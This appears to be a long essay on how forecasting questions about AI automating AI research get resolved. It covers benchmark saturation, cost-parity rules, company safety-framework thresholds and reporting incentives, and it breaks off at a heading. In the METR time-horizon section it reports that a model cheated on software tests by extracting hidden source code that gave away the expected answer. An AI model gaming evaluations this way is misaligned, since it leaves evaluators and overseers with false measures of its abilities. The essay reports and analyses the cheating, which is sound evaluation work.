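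Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because they took it to be the best of five attempts, but Epoch AI's table lists it as the score after o3. Two people measuring progress from the starting score could therefore be using figures almost 17 points apart.

The other main rule is human cost parity. The AI may not use more computing power than the wages of people doing the same work to the same standard would buy. The AI will usually solve only some of the questions, so the organisers need a way to say what "the same standard" would have cost. Manifold gives the procedure:

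1. Estimate what it would cost people to solve each question, and rank the questions from cheapest to most expensive.
2. If the AI solves N% of the questions, add up the human costs of the cheapest N%.
3. For every question the AI doesn't solve, add the cost of the most expensive question in that cheapest N%.

Suppose ten questions would cost people $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 to solve, and an AI solves six. The six cheapest cost $100 + $200 + $300 + $400 + $500 + $600 = $2,100. Each of the four unsolved questions counts as $600, the cost of the sixth cheapest, which adds 4 × $600 = $2,400. The AI's result counts if its run cost no more than $2,100 + $2,400 = $4,500.

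In general, if the costs in ascending order are c₁ to cₙ and the AI solves m questions, the budget is:

B(m) = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ + (n − m) × cₘ

This is what people would spend if they gave up on any question once it had cost them cₘ. In the example, they'd solve the six cheapest questions and waste $600 on each of the other four. The AI needn't have solved the same six, since only the number solved matters. Solving a seventh question would raise the budget to $2,800 + 3 × $700 = $4,900.

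Comparing AI and human costs takes only simple arithmetic, but the human costs are mostly guesses. METR has tried to make this comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated people spent about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% improvement, but stressed that this was very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. The best model was cheaper than human labour for improvements costing up to about $3,300 and more expensive beyond that, while the weakest was never cheaper. So whether AI has reached cost parity can depend on how much is spent.

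### When the tasks become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when AI systems score so high on it that their scores no longer show which is better. METR's time horizon, which is widely used in forecasting questions, now has this problem at the top of its range.

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has an AI attempt each task six times, and fits a curve for the AI's chance of success on tasks of different lengths. The curve has roughly this form:

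P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b is how steeply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. To find h, METR needs both tasks that the AI usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. But only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

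The estimates have become very imprecise as a result. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

One option in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* resolves yes if METR publishes a 50% time horizon above 20 hours. Traders gave it a 96% chance in June 2026, although 20 hours was already in the range where METR considered its estimates unreliable.

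The same month, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 20 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
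| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The 20-hour option could resolve Yes or No on the same set of test runs. METR's standard method points to No, but METR considers none of the three values robust, and its policy is to publish time horizons only when it can stand behind them. It also warns that its page isn't a complete record of the most capable models. In September, the page still had no results for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A model could pass 20 hours without METR publishing a number that would resolve the option.

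Revising a benchmark can also change an AI's score when the AI stays the same. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. A question about whether any model released by August 2025 had a time horizon above three hours would have changed from No to Yes. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results.

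New results can exceed a forecast before the survey closes, even when the measurement is clean. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a question on the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of 2026. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and experts, top forecasters and the public gave median forecasts of between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts at 4 hours.

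METR replaced its tasks again on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the new set has much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

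If "about a working week" (roughly 40 hours) is a 50% time horizon, the 20-hour option should resolve Yes. But traders bought their shares when METR used different tasks, and the January revision showed how much a new set can change the result. The option's rules specify only the source, so the creator will probably accept whatever METR publishes. That seems reasonable, though it means the traders were also betting on METR's choice of tasks.

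### When a benchmark is discredited

SWE-bench Verified used to be the standard test of AI coding. It has 500 real problems from public software projects, and an AI solves one if its fix passes the project's automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder explained why in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*: leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

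The 59.4% of 138 problems with faulty tests amount to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. An AI that fixed every problem correctly but failed wherever the tests were faulty would score about 84%. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI had found it slightly puzzling that scores didn't get closer to 90%, but doubted that faulty questions were the reason because it believed only 5–10% of them had errors. The audit makes faulty tests a more plausible explanation than they seemed then. But 84% can't be a hard limit, since models had between them solved 87% of the problems.

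Other forecasts used the same benchmark. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the best actual score as 74.5% and calls this surprisingly slow progress. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave an 85% chance that AI would score over 90% by the end of August 2026. Because the benchmark has faulty tests and leaked problems, a score above 90% could partly reflect memorised answers, and a lower score might not mean much either.

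Most fallback rules apply when a source disappears, so a discredited benchmark doesn't trigger them. Anyone can still run SWE-bench Verified and get a number, and a question that uses it will resolve normally unless the question writer planned for the benchmark being discredited. The writer could specify that the question will be annulled if the benchmark's creator or another named body withdraws its support. That would leave some forecasts unscored, but I think few forecasters would want to be scored on the results of tests that reject correct answers.

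### When a company owns the test

OpenAI-Proof Q&A comes closer to real AI research than the other benchmarks because it uses the kind of problems that delay engineers and researchers. But OpenAI controls the problems and reports the scores. The Manifold market resolves to the best performance reported by the end of 2026, and the range it rated most likely, 30–40%, had a probability of only 20%. The latest official version counts if OpenAI changes the set of tasks, and the question is annulled if OpenAI publishes no results in 2026.

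The annulment rule is fair to forecasters, but it means they should forecast the score assuming OpenAI publishes one. Suppose high and low scores are equally likely, and OpenAI would publish a high score 90% of the time and a low one 30% of the time. Then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, of the questions that resolve will have a high score. Anyone who treats the market's 75% as the chance that OpenAI's AI is good at research would be too confident.

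People can also overestimate how secretive companies will be. Epoch AI looked at the reasons respondents gave for their 2025 forecasts on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and found that many had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. It thinks this is one reason the median forecast was 20 points too low. Those respondents were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what AI could do.

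OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has its problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI also runs its own tests, so at least one other organisation can check OpenAI's claims.

### What a high score is evidence of

An AI that scored 1.5 on all seven RE-Bench tasks at a fair cost might still be unable to automate AI research. Epoch AI points out that the tasks are very "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Each task also comes with a problem that somebody has already judged worth solving and a number that shows whether the AI is getting closer, and researchers spend much of their effort looking for both.

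METR's time-horizon tasks, some of which come from RE-Bench, have similar limits. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites several that METR lists: a program scores every task, the AI never has to work with or compete against anyone, and few tasks punish mistakes or make it economise on a limited resource. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. This goes too far, because an AI that couldn't do these tasks would be unlikely to replace them. METR says that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, and compares its human times to those of a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project.

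AI does worse when its work is judged by people instead of a program. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog cites a METR finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The commenter says Claude Sonnet 4.5's implied time horizon drops from about 50 minutes to about 8 minutes when maintainers decide what counts as success.

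Naam finds a larger gap inside AI companies. From figures published by OpenAI and Google, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had to adjust OpenAI's figure for impossible or unclear requests. Time horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because a company's own experts work faster than METR's testers, by as much as ten times on an estimate Naam cites, so the same task counts as shorter. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave the extrapolated horizons three or four times as long.

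The 2025 survey gives another reason to doubt that benchmark scores are a good guide to when AI will automate research. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. Their average forecasting scores were −0.014 and +0.059, a difference that could easily be chance. If benchmark scores were a good guide, one might expect whichever group is right about the timing to predict them better. As Epoch AI notes, two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Resolving more questions about the scores won't settle that disagreement.

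METR's newest tasks are meant to be closer to research. In one, AI designs new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judge the results. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A forecasting question based on this task would need to specify which of those verdicts counts. METR's September evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) had already combined five tasks, including the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. These are better proxies for research than RE-Bench, but the more they depend on human judgment, the less a question can be resolved by simply looking up a score, which is what made benchmarks attractive to question writers.

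The best defence of benchmarks is that outsiders can check them, while more direct evidence is usually unavailable to them. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Forecasters therefore can't verify the conclusion, however good METR's work was, but anyone with access to a model and enough money can rerun a public benchmark.

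The argument that benchmark questions are easier to resolve fairly is strong for public benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, although that one turned out to be faulty. It is weaker for METR's time horizon, because METR keeps some tasks private so that AI companies can't train on them, and it doesn't apply to OpenAI-Proof Q&A. The argument also doesn't show that the scores measure research ability.

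Low benchmark scores are more informative than high ones. An AI that fails at clean, short problems with instant feedback is very unlikely to be able to run a research programme, provided its testers gave it a fair chance. A high score is much weaker evidence of research ability, because the AI may still lack skills the benchmark doesn't test. A question writer could therefore require a high score and add a second condition about the research work itself. Evidence for the second condition would have to come largely from the companies that do the research.

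## Company reports and announcements as the deciding source

An AI company knows better than outsiders how much its models contribute to its own research, so some question writers rely on the company's reports to resolve their questions. They pick a safety-framework threshold, which is a capability level that a company defines in its own safety policy, and ask when the company will first report reaching it. This saves the question writer a lot of work because the company has already defined the threshold and committed to testing for it, but the company also decides whether it has reached the threshold and when to report it.

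### Six thresholds and their expected dates

In July 2025, the Risk Threshold Forecasting community posted a set of such questions on Metaculus. *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) covers OpenAI's two levels of AI self-improvement. *When will Google first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) and *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) cover similar levels at those companies. Users who copied the questions to Manifold quoted OpenAI's and Google's definitions of these levels, and NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* paraphrases Anthropic's.

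| Level | Definition | Median date in November 2025 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | 16 December 2028 | 45 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Recursive self-improvement, "i.e., fully automated AI R&D" | September 2031 | 45 |
| Google, Autonomy 1 | "Can fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost" | 11 February 2029 | 6 |
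| Google, Uplift 1 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | 24 February 2029 | 6 |
| Anthropic, level 4 | Could fully automate the role of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | 14 August 2027 | 2 |
| Anthropic, level 5 | Could make the scaling-up of AI accelerate too quickly | 22 February 2028 | 2 |

The companies set their thresholds at different levels. OpenAI's Critical level requires either an AI agent that outdoes human research scientists or a "generational" improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the old one. Google's Uplift 1 requires only about a doubling of the pace of research. If AI doubled that pace at both companies, Google might have a threshold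 to report while OpenAI was still far from reaching Critical through faster generational improvement.

Some of the dates are hard to make sense of. The six forecasters expected Google to automate its entire research pipeline (Autonomy 1) 13 days before AI doubled the pace of progress (Uplift 1). But Uplift 1 should come well before Autonomy 1, because AI could double the pace while people still did much of the work. Forecasters also put Google's full automation more than two and a half years before OpenAI's, probably because different people answered the two questions. Only two forecasters answered the Anthropic question, so if one changed their mind, its medians could move by months or years.

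The OpenAI question has the most forecasters, but its medians moved quickly too. On 1 October 2025, it had 42 forecasters on Metaculus, with a median of 7 April 2029 for High and October 2032 for Critical. By 17 November, it had 45 forecasters, and the Critical median had moved 13 months earlier.

The Manifold copies are thinly traded and no more consistent. Traders gave OpenAI a 46% chance of reporting High before January 2028. In *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"*, they gave Google a higher chance, 55%, of reporting Autonomy 1 by the same date, although a company would surely have something like a good engineering assistant before it automated all its research. *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* concerns the next step on Anthropic's scale of AI Safety Levels. It showed 50% for before January 2028 and 48% for before July 2028, but the second figure can't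 be lower than the first, because anything that happens before January has also happened before July.

### From a test to a resolution

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company describes how it decides whether a model has reached one. Between the test and the resolution of a forecasting question there are four steps:

1. Before a new frontier model's first release, Google runs "early warning evaluations" and compares the results with an alert threshold, which should give warning before a model reaches the CCL itself.
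2. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and consults outside experts "as needed".
3. Google publishes its verdict in a model card, a document about how it built and tested the model.
4. The adjudicator reads the card and resolves the question or leaves it open.

Google relied heavily on judgment when it assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model in the spring of 2025. It ruled out Autonomy 1 because the model was "still far from matching human performance on RE-Bench", a benchmark that covers only some of the skills needed to automate research. Google had no dedicated test for Uplift 1 and concluded "Likely no". It based this on what it called an inability argument, that a model that did so much worse than experts on RE-Bench probably couldn't speed up much of the research process.

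The inability argument was reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't work for models with high scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 that November, above the expert reference score, so Google would need another reason to conclude that later models had not reached the thresholds.

Google's framework now also permits Google to use its own progress in speeding up machine learning research as evidence of whether a model is near the research thresholds. It allows this because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than Google to speed up that research. When it assesses the danger of a model helping hackers, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to get the most out of the model. Google's own progress is probably better evidence than RE-Bench, but no adjudicator can check it. Google also concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective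 analysis".

FutureSearch reports that Google marked both research levels "CCL not reached" in the card for Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model. FutureSearch's AI forecaster estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google will report crossing one of these levels by the end of 2027.

A model card can also come out after the model. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without one. If the model had crossed a threshold, the public could have been using it for weeks before anyone could resolve the question. Google also revises its cards, and its *Model cards* list gives only one "published or updated" date for each: 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 October 2026 for Argon. An adjudicator who needs the date of Google's first report would have to find older versions.

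In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, a capability that is essentially the old level 4. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, AI had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy too, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026), which had also seen non-public material, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

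By August, Anthropic was "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A question that resolves on the first report of a crossing stays open whether the company is certain that its model falls short or only thinks so based on what 16 employees said.

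### When a company rewrites its framework

AI Digest's 2025 survey included four questions on the risk levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2023. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, while the questions were open. Epoch AI gives the results:

| Risk area | Change the survey asked about | Median probability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
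| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Annulled |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |

The new framework had no Persuasion category, so the organisers annulled the persuasion question. The framework also had no Model autonomy category, but OpenAI had already rated two models, o3-mini and deep research, as Medium on autonomy under the old framework, and the autonomy question resolved Yes.

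The Persuasion question could have resolved Yes at any time before April, but after that it could not resolve either way. If adjudicators always annul questions when a framework is rewritten, the record keeps early Yes resolutions but loses questions that would have resolved No, which makes forecasters who expected little progress look worse than they should.

Annulling the Persuasion question changed whether the median forecasts scored better than answering 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts had Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and about 0.12, for an average of 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50%. If the organisers had resolved Persuasion as No, on the grounds that OpenAI never reported the change, the average would have been 0.233, slightly better than answering 50%. Annulment was still fairer, since the forecasters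 were predicting what models could do and had no reason to expect OpenAI to abolish the category.

Anthropic has changed its policy even more often. When the Metaculus question opened, the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* was in force. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safety and security measures each required. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced these with a table of capability thresholds and recommendations for the whole industry. In April, it clarified its threshold for AI research, which now concerns AI doubling the rate of progress, and said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy's substance.

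On 2 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card (also called a model card) for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic amended the prospectus the next day to say it had determined that "we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

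Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the policy applies when Anthropic observes or anticipates a doubling of the pace, so expected progress can count.

A Metaculus administrator could now justify at least three decisions on the question about levels 4 and 5:

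- **Resolve level 5 as Yes.** The old level 5 and the new threshold both concern acceleration. This would put level 5 about fifteen months ahead of the forecasters' median date and leave level 4, the easier one, open.
- **Annul the question.** Anthropic no longer uses the definitions that people were forecasting, much as OpenAI no longer had a Persuasion category.
- **Leave it open.** The question is about when "an AI system" reaches a level, and Anthropic has not named a system that has.

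Leaving the question open seems closest to the text, which Metaculus usually follows. But Anthropic may never again report on levels 4 and 5 under those names, in which case the question would stay open until 2041.

Google's change looks milder. The levels that FutureSearch describes in the Argon card are called automation and acceleration instead of Autonomy 1 and Uplift 1, and an adjudicator can match the new names to the old ones if the definitions are close enough. Google has also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which are lower than CCLs. A headline that Google's AI had "reached a capability level" in machine learning research might now refer to one of these, and reaching one shouldn't resolve the Metaculus question.

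Another question in the series, *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), refers to "CBRN risk level 4", but Anthropic's current threshold for chemical and biological weapons is called CB-2. Anthropic published at least six versions of its policy between September 2023 and April 2026. At that rate, it would publish dozens more during a question that runs until 2041.

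A question writer can guard against this by naming a version. One Manifold market about Anthropic's first ASL-3 model uses version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety levels and resolves on the company's "first clear public disclosure". It also has an unusually good fallback rule. If Anthropic adopts a policy that would prevent the disclosure, permanently stops developing AI or ceases to operate, the market resolves N/A after six months. Naming a version keeps the definition stable, but the company may stop testing its models against that version.

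Some question writers have asked about an AI Safety Level (ASL) before it was defined. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* includes Anthropic's statement that ASL-4 was "not yet defined". Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released a model under ASL-3 without publishing a full definition of ASL-4. Anthropic replied that its policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that since October 2024 the levels had referred to sets of safeguards. So while people were betting on the question, its meaning had changed from whether a model was ASL-4 to whether it needed ASL-4 safeguards.

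### "We cannot rule it out"

The model in Obsolete's report was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to it without determining that it had crossed the relevant CBRN threshold, because the company couldn't rule that out. Companies often use this kind of precautionary wording.

The closest precedent is the CBRN question in the 2025 survey. One way a model could be rated High under OpenAI's 2023 framework was if it could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a CBRN threat. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the product as High for biological and chemical risks as a precaution, but said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The survey's organisers nevertheless resolved the question Yes. Epoch AI was also tentative when it later wrote that a newer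 model, GPT-5.2, "seems to have met this bar".

This precedent doesn't fully apply to the Metaculus questions. The survey question was whether the risk level would increase, and OpenAI assigns the risk level, so treating a model as High is arguably enough. The Metaculus question is when OpenAI will first report that a system "has achieved" a level. A company that treats its model as High as a precaution has not reported that. On a strict reading, the same precautionary wording would therefore count in the survey but not on Metaculus.

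The choice matters because a company can say it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold even when it thinks this unlikely. Suppose a company applies its safeguards as soon as it sees a 20% chance of a crossing. If its estimates are good, only about one in five of its precautionary declarations will concern a model that has crossed. The company may be right to act on those odds, but a forecaster who counts every declaration as a crossing would greatly overestimate AI's abilities. Worse tests make this error more likely, because a company can't rule out a capability it can't measure.

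The delay between a precautionary statement and a firm one is sometimes short. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Counting the precautionary statement instead of the firm one would change the resolution date of Metaculus' sister question on cybersecurity by less than a month. The question's only forecaster in October 2025 expected the Critical level on 23 April 2027.

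Questions can avoid the problem by asking about safeguards. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* resolves Yes if Anthropic formally states before 21 May 2027 that a model has crossed any of three next-tier thresholds, or if it activates equivalent safeguards. A precautionary declaration counts as long as Anthropic acts on it.

But the prospectus of 10 November poses a different problem for this wording. In it, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold without attributing this to any model, so FutureSearch's AI forecaster concluded that the statement doesn't resolve the question. It still gave a 78% chance of Yes, mainly because Anthropic's policy now requires measures such as closer monitoring of its internal development, and the company is due to publish another risk report around February 2027. It also warned that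 Anthropic might call the new measures "policy updates", in which case the question could resolve No even though Anthropic had announced the threshold and taken the precautions.

### Announcements without a definition

Some questions set no threshold and ask only whether a company will make a claim. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rules of a Polymarket market, which resolves Yes if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" by 31 December 2026. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". On 3 June 2026 the market stood at 12%, after trades worth about $78,000. Kalshi's similar market had stood at 15% in April.

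Settling this market doesn't require OpenAI to test anything or traders to agree on what AGI is, so it is easier to settle than the threshold questions as long as OpenAI stays silent or issues a formal announcement. It would be harder to settle if Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, remarked in an interview that "we basically have AGI now". He is clearly an official representative, but traders could dispute whether a remark counts as an announcement and whether "basically" disqualifies it. ClearMarket, which grades the clarity of market rules, gave this market's rules a C, partly because they don't cover what happens if the sources conflict.

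Metaculus' *When will it be reported (in mainstream media) that Open AI thinks* (2024) measures the technology even less directly. It concerns when mainstream media will report that OpenAI thinks it has reached "level 2 AI", meaning human-level reasoners. A forecaster has to judge what the AI can do, what OpenAI believes about it, whether that belief becomes public and whether journalists think it worth a story. Only one person made a forecast. OpenAI's "automated research intern", which it announced in September 2026, is also the company's own milestone, and an intern falls short of the mid-career engineer in the definition of High.

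An AGI announcement also commits OpenAI to less than a threshold report does. If OpenAI reports that a model is High or Critical, its own policy requires safeguards, so it has some reason not to make that report carelessly. The market's rules attach no such consequence to the word "AGI".

### Reasons to report too much or too little

Companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress. Anthropic announced in a filing that it had met its research threshold. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the same filing offered shares worth up to $64.4 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the company's first prospectus closely, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. Investors who believe in that plan could see meeting the threshold as good news.

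A company selling shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose a risk it knows about, and Anthropic's determination that it had met its threshold obliges it to take further precautions. METR's finding that the pace of development at Anthropic had very roughly doubled also makes the determination plausible. It would therefore be too cynical to conclude that Anthropic made the determination to sell shares.

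Companies also have reasons to under-report. A company that declares that it has reached a threshold may have to pay for extra security and delay a release, and it invites questions from regulators and journalists. Anthropic used to have an even stronger reason. Semafor reports that under the company's earlier policy, reaching certain thresholds would have obliged it to stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and declared nine months later that it had met the research threshold. The timing doesn't show that the first led to the second, but a company can more easily admit to reaching a threshold if it no longer has to stop training as a result.

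A lower cost of reporting makes reports more frequent, though not necessarily more informative. Let c be the probability that a company's AI has crossed a threshold, a the probability that the company reports a crossing if it has happened, and b the probability that it reports one if it hasn't, whether from caution or for publicity. The chance that a reported crossing is real is then:

P(crossed | reported) = ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)

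With c = 30%, a = 70% and b = 20%, the chance of a report is 0.21 + 0.14 = 35%, and a report is right 0.21 / 0.35 = 60% of the time. If reporting becomes easier, so that a rises to 90% and b to 40%, the chance of a report rises to 55%, but only 49% of reports are right. A forecaster should then give Yes a higher probability, even though readers should trust a Yes resolution less.

The 2025 survey is the best available evidence on how well forecasters judge these incentives. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its CBRN level to High. Epoch AI thinks this was mainly because they underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise. It thinks they also overrated the company's incentive to under-report, as they did on Cybench, but considers this a small part of the explanation because the same incentive would have applied to the other risk areas, where the median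 forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

The survey's three resolved threshold questions all came out Yes. If the median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65% had been right and the questions independent, the chance of three Yes results would have been about 12%, so the result is only mild evidence that forecasters were too sceptical. All three questions concerned OpenAI, and two asked only about a rise from Low to Medium. A company has much less to lose by reporting that a model is Medium than by reporting that AI has taken over its research.

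## Headcount, hiring and measured speed-ups as evidence

An adjudicator who doesn't want to take a company's word about its models can look for the models' effects instead. If AI does the work of researchers, a company should need fewer researchers for the same amount of research, AI should write most of the code, and new models should improve faster. Some of these effects are easy to count, but they all have other causes too, and some may not appear even when AI does most of the research.

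### Staff numbers

Metaculus has asked whether the number of AI workers will fall by 2027. Its Labor Automation Tournament has another 93 questions on jobs, wages and the adoption of AI, including one on how much the number of software developers working in the US will change by 2030 and 2035. Government statisticians already count workers and have no stake in AI, so questions like the one on developers should be easy to settle.

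Broad employment figures are weak evidence about AI research, though. The median forecast on Metaculus is that total US employment will barely change between 2025 and 2027 and will fall by about 3.3% by 2035. If AI replaced 10,000 researchers at the leading companies and none of them found another job, employment would fall by about 0.006% in a country with roughly 160 million workers. Headcounts also miss changes in hours. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expect the working week to become nearly two hours shorter by 2035, and taking two hours off a 40-hour week cuts labour by 5% without anyone losing a job.

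A question about the staff of one AI company is more relevant. Publicly traded American companies report their headcount every year, and investors can sue over false figures. But the total includes salespeople and lawyers, so a company could halve its research staff while its headcount grew.

A growing company can also automate most of its research and keep hiring researchers. Suppose it has 1,000 of them, AI takes over half the work, and the company now wants four times as much research. It needs 4 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 2,000 researchers. In general, if the amount of research grows by a factor g and AI does a share a of it:

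researchers after / researchers before = g × (1 − a)

If a company automates a share a of its research and does g times as much research as before, it needs fewer researchers only if g is less than 1 / (1 − a). A company that had automated 90% of its research would still need more researchers if it did more than ten times as much. Automation can also give a company a reason to hire people, such as code reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model, Claude, wrote more of the code.

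A steady or growing number of researchers is only weak evidence against automation. A fall isn't strong evidence for it either, because companies also lose researchers to rivals or run short of money, and employers may prefer to blame layoffs on AI. One forecaster on the Metaculus hub doubts that AI directly caused most of the job losses attributed to it.

To count only researchers, a question writer has to decide who qualifies as one. Some AI companies call both researchers and engineers "members of technical staff", and a job can change while its title stays the same. Someone who wrote training code in 2024 may now spend the day checking code that AI wrote. The creator of Manifold's senior-level market dealt with this by defining the job as it was in 2024, but payroll records don't show which employees still do that work.

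Hiring should respond sooner than headcount, since a company can leave vacancies unfilled long before it dismisses anyone. The effect would probably appear first among junior staff. Question writers could ask whether a company hired fewer than, say, 20 entry-level researchers in a year, but the company may not publish that number. Job adverts are a loose substitute because one advert can lead to ten hires or none.

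### AI-written code

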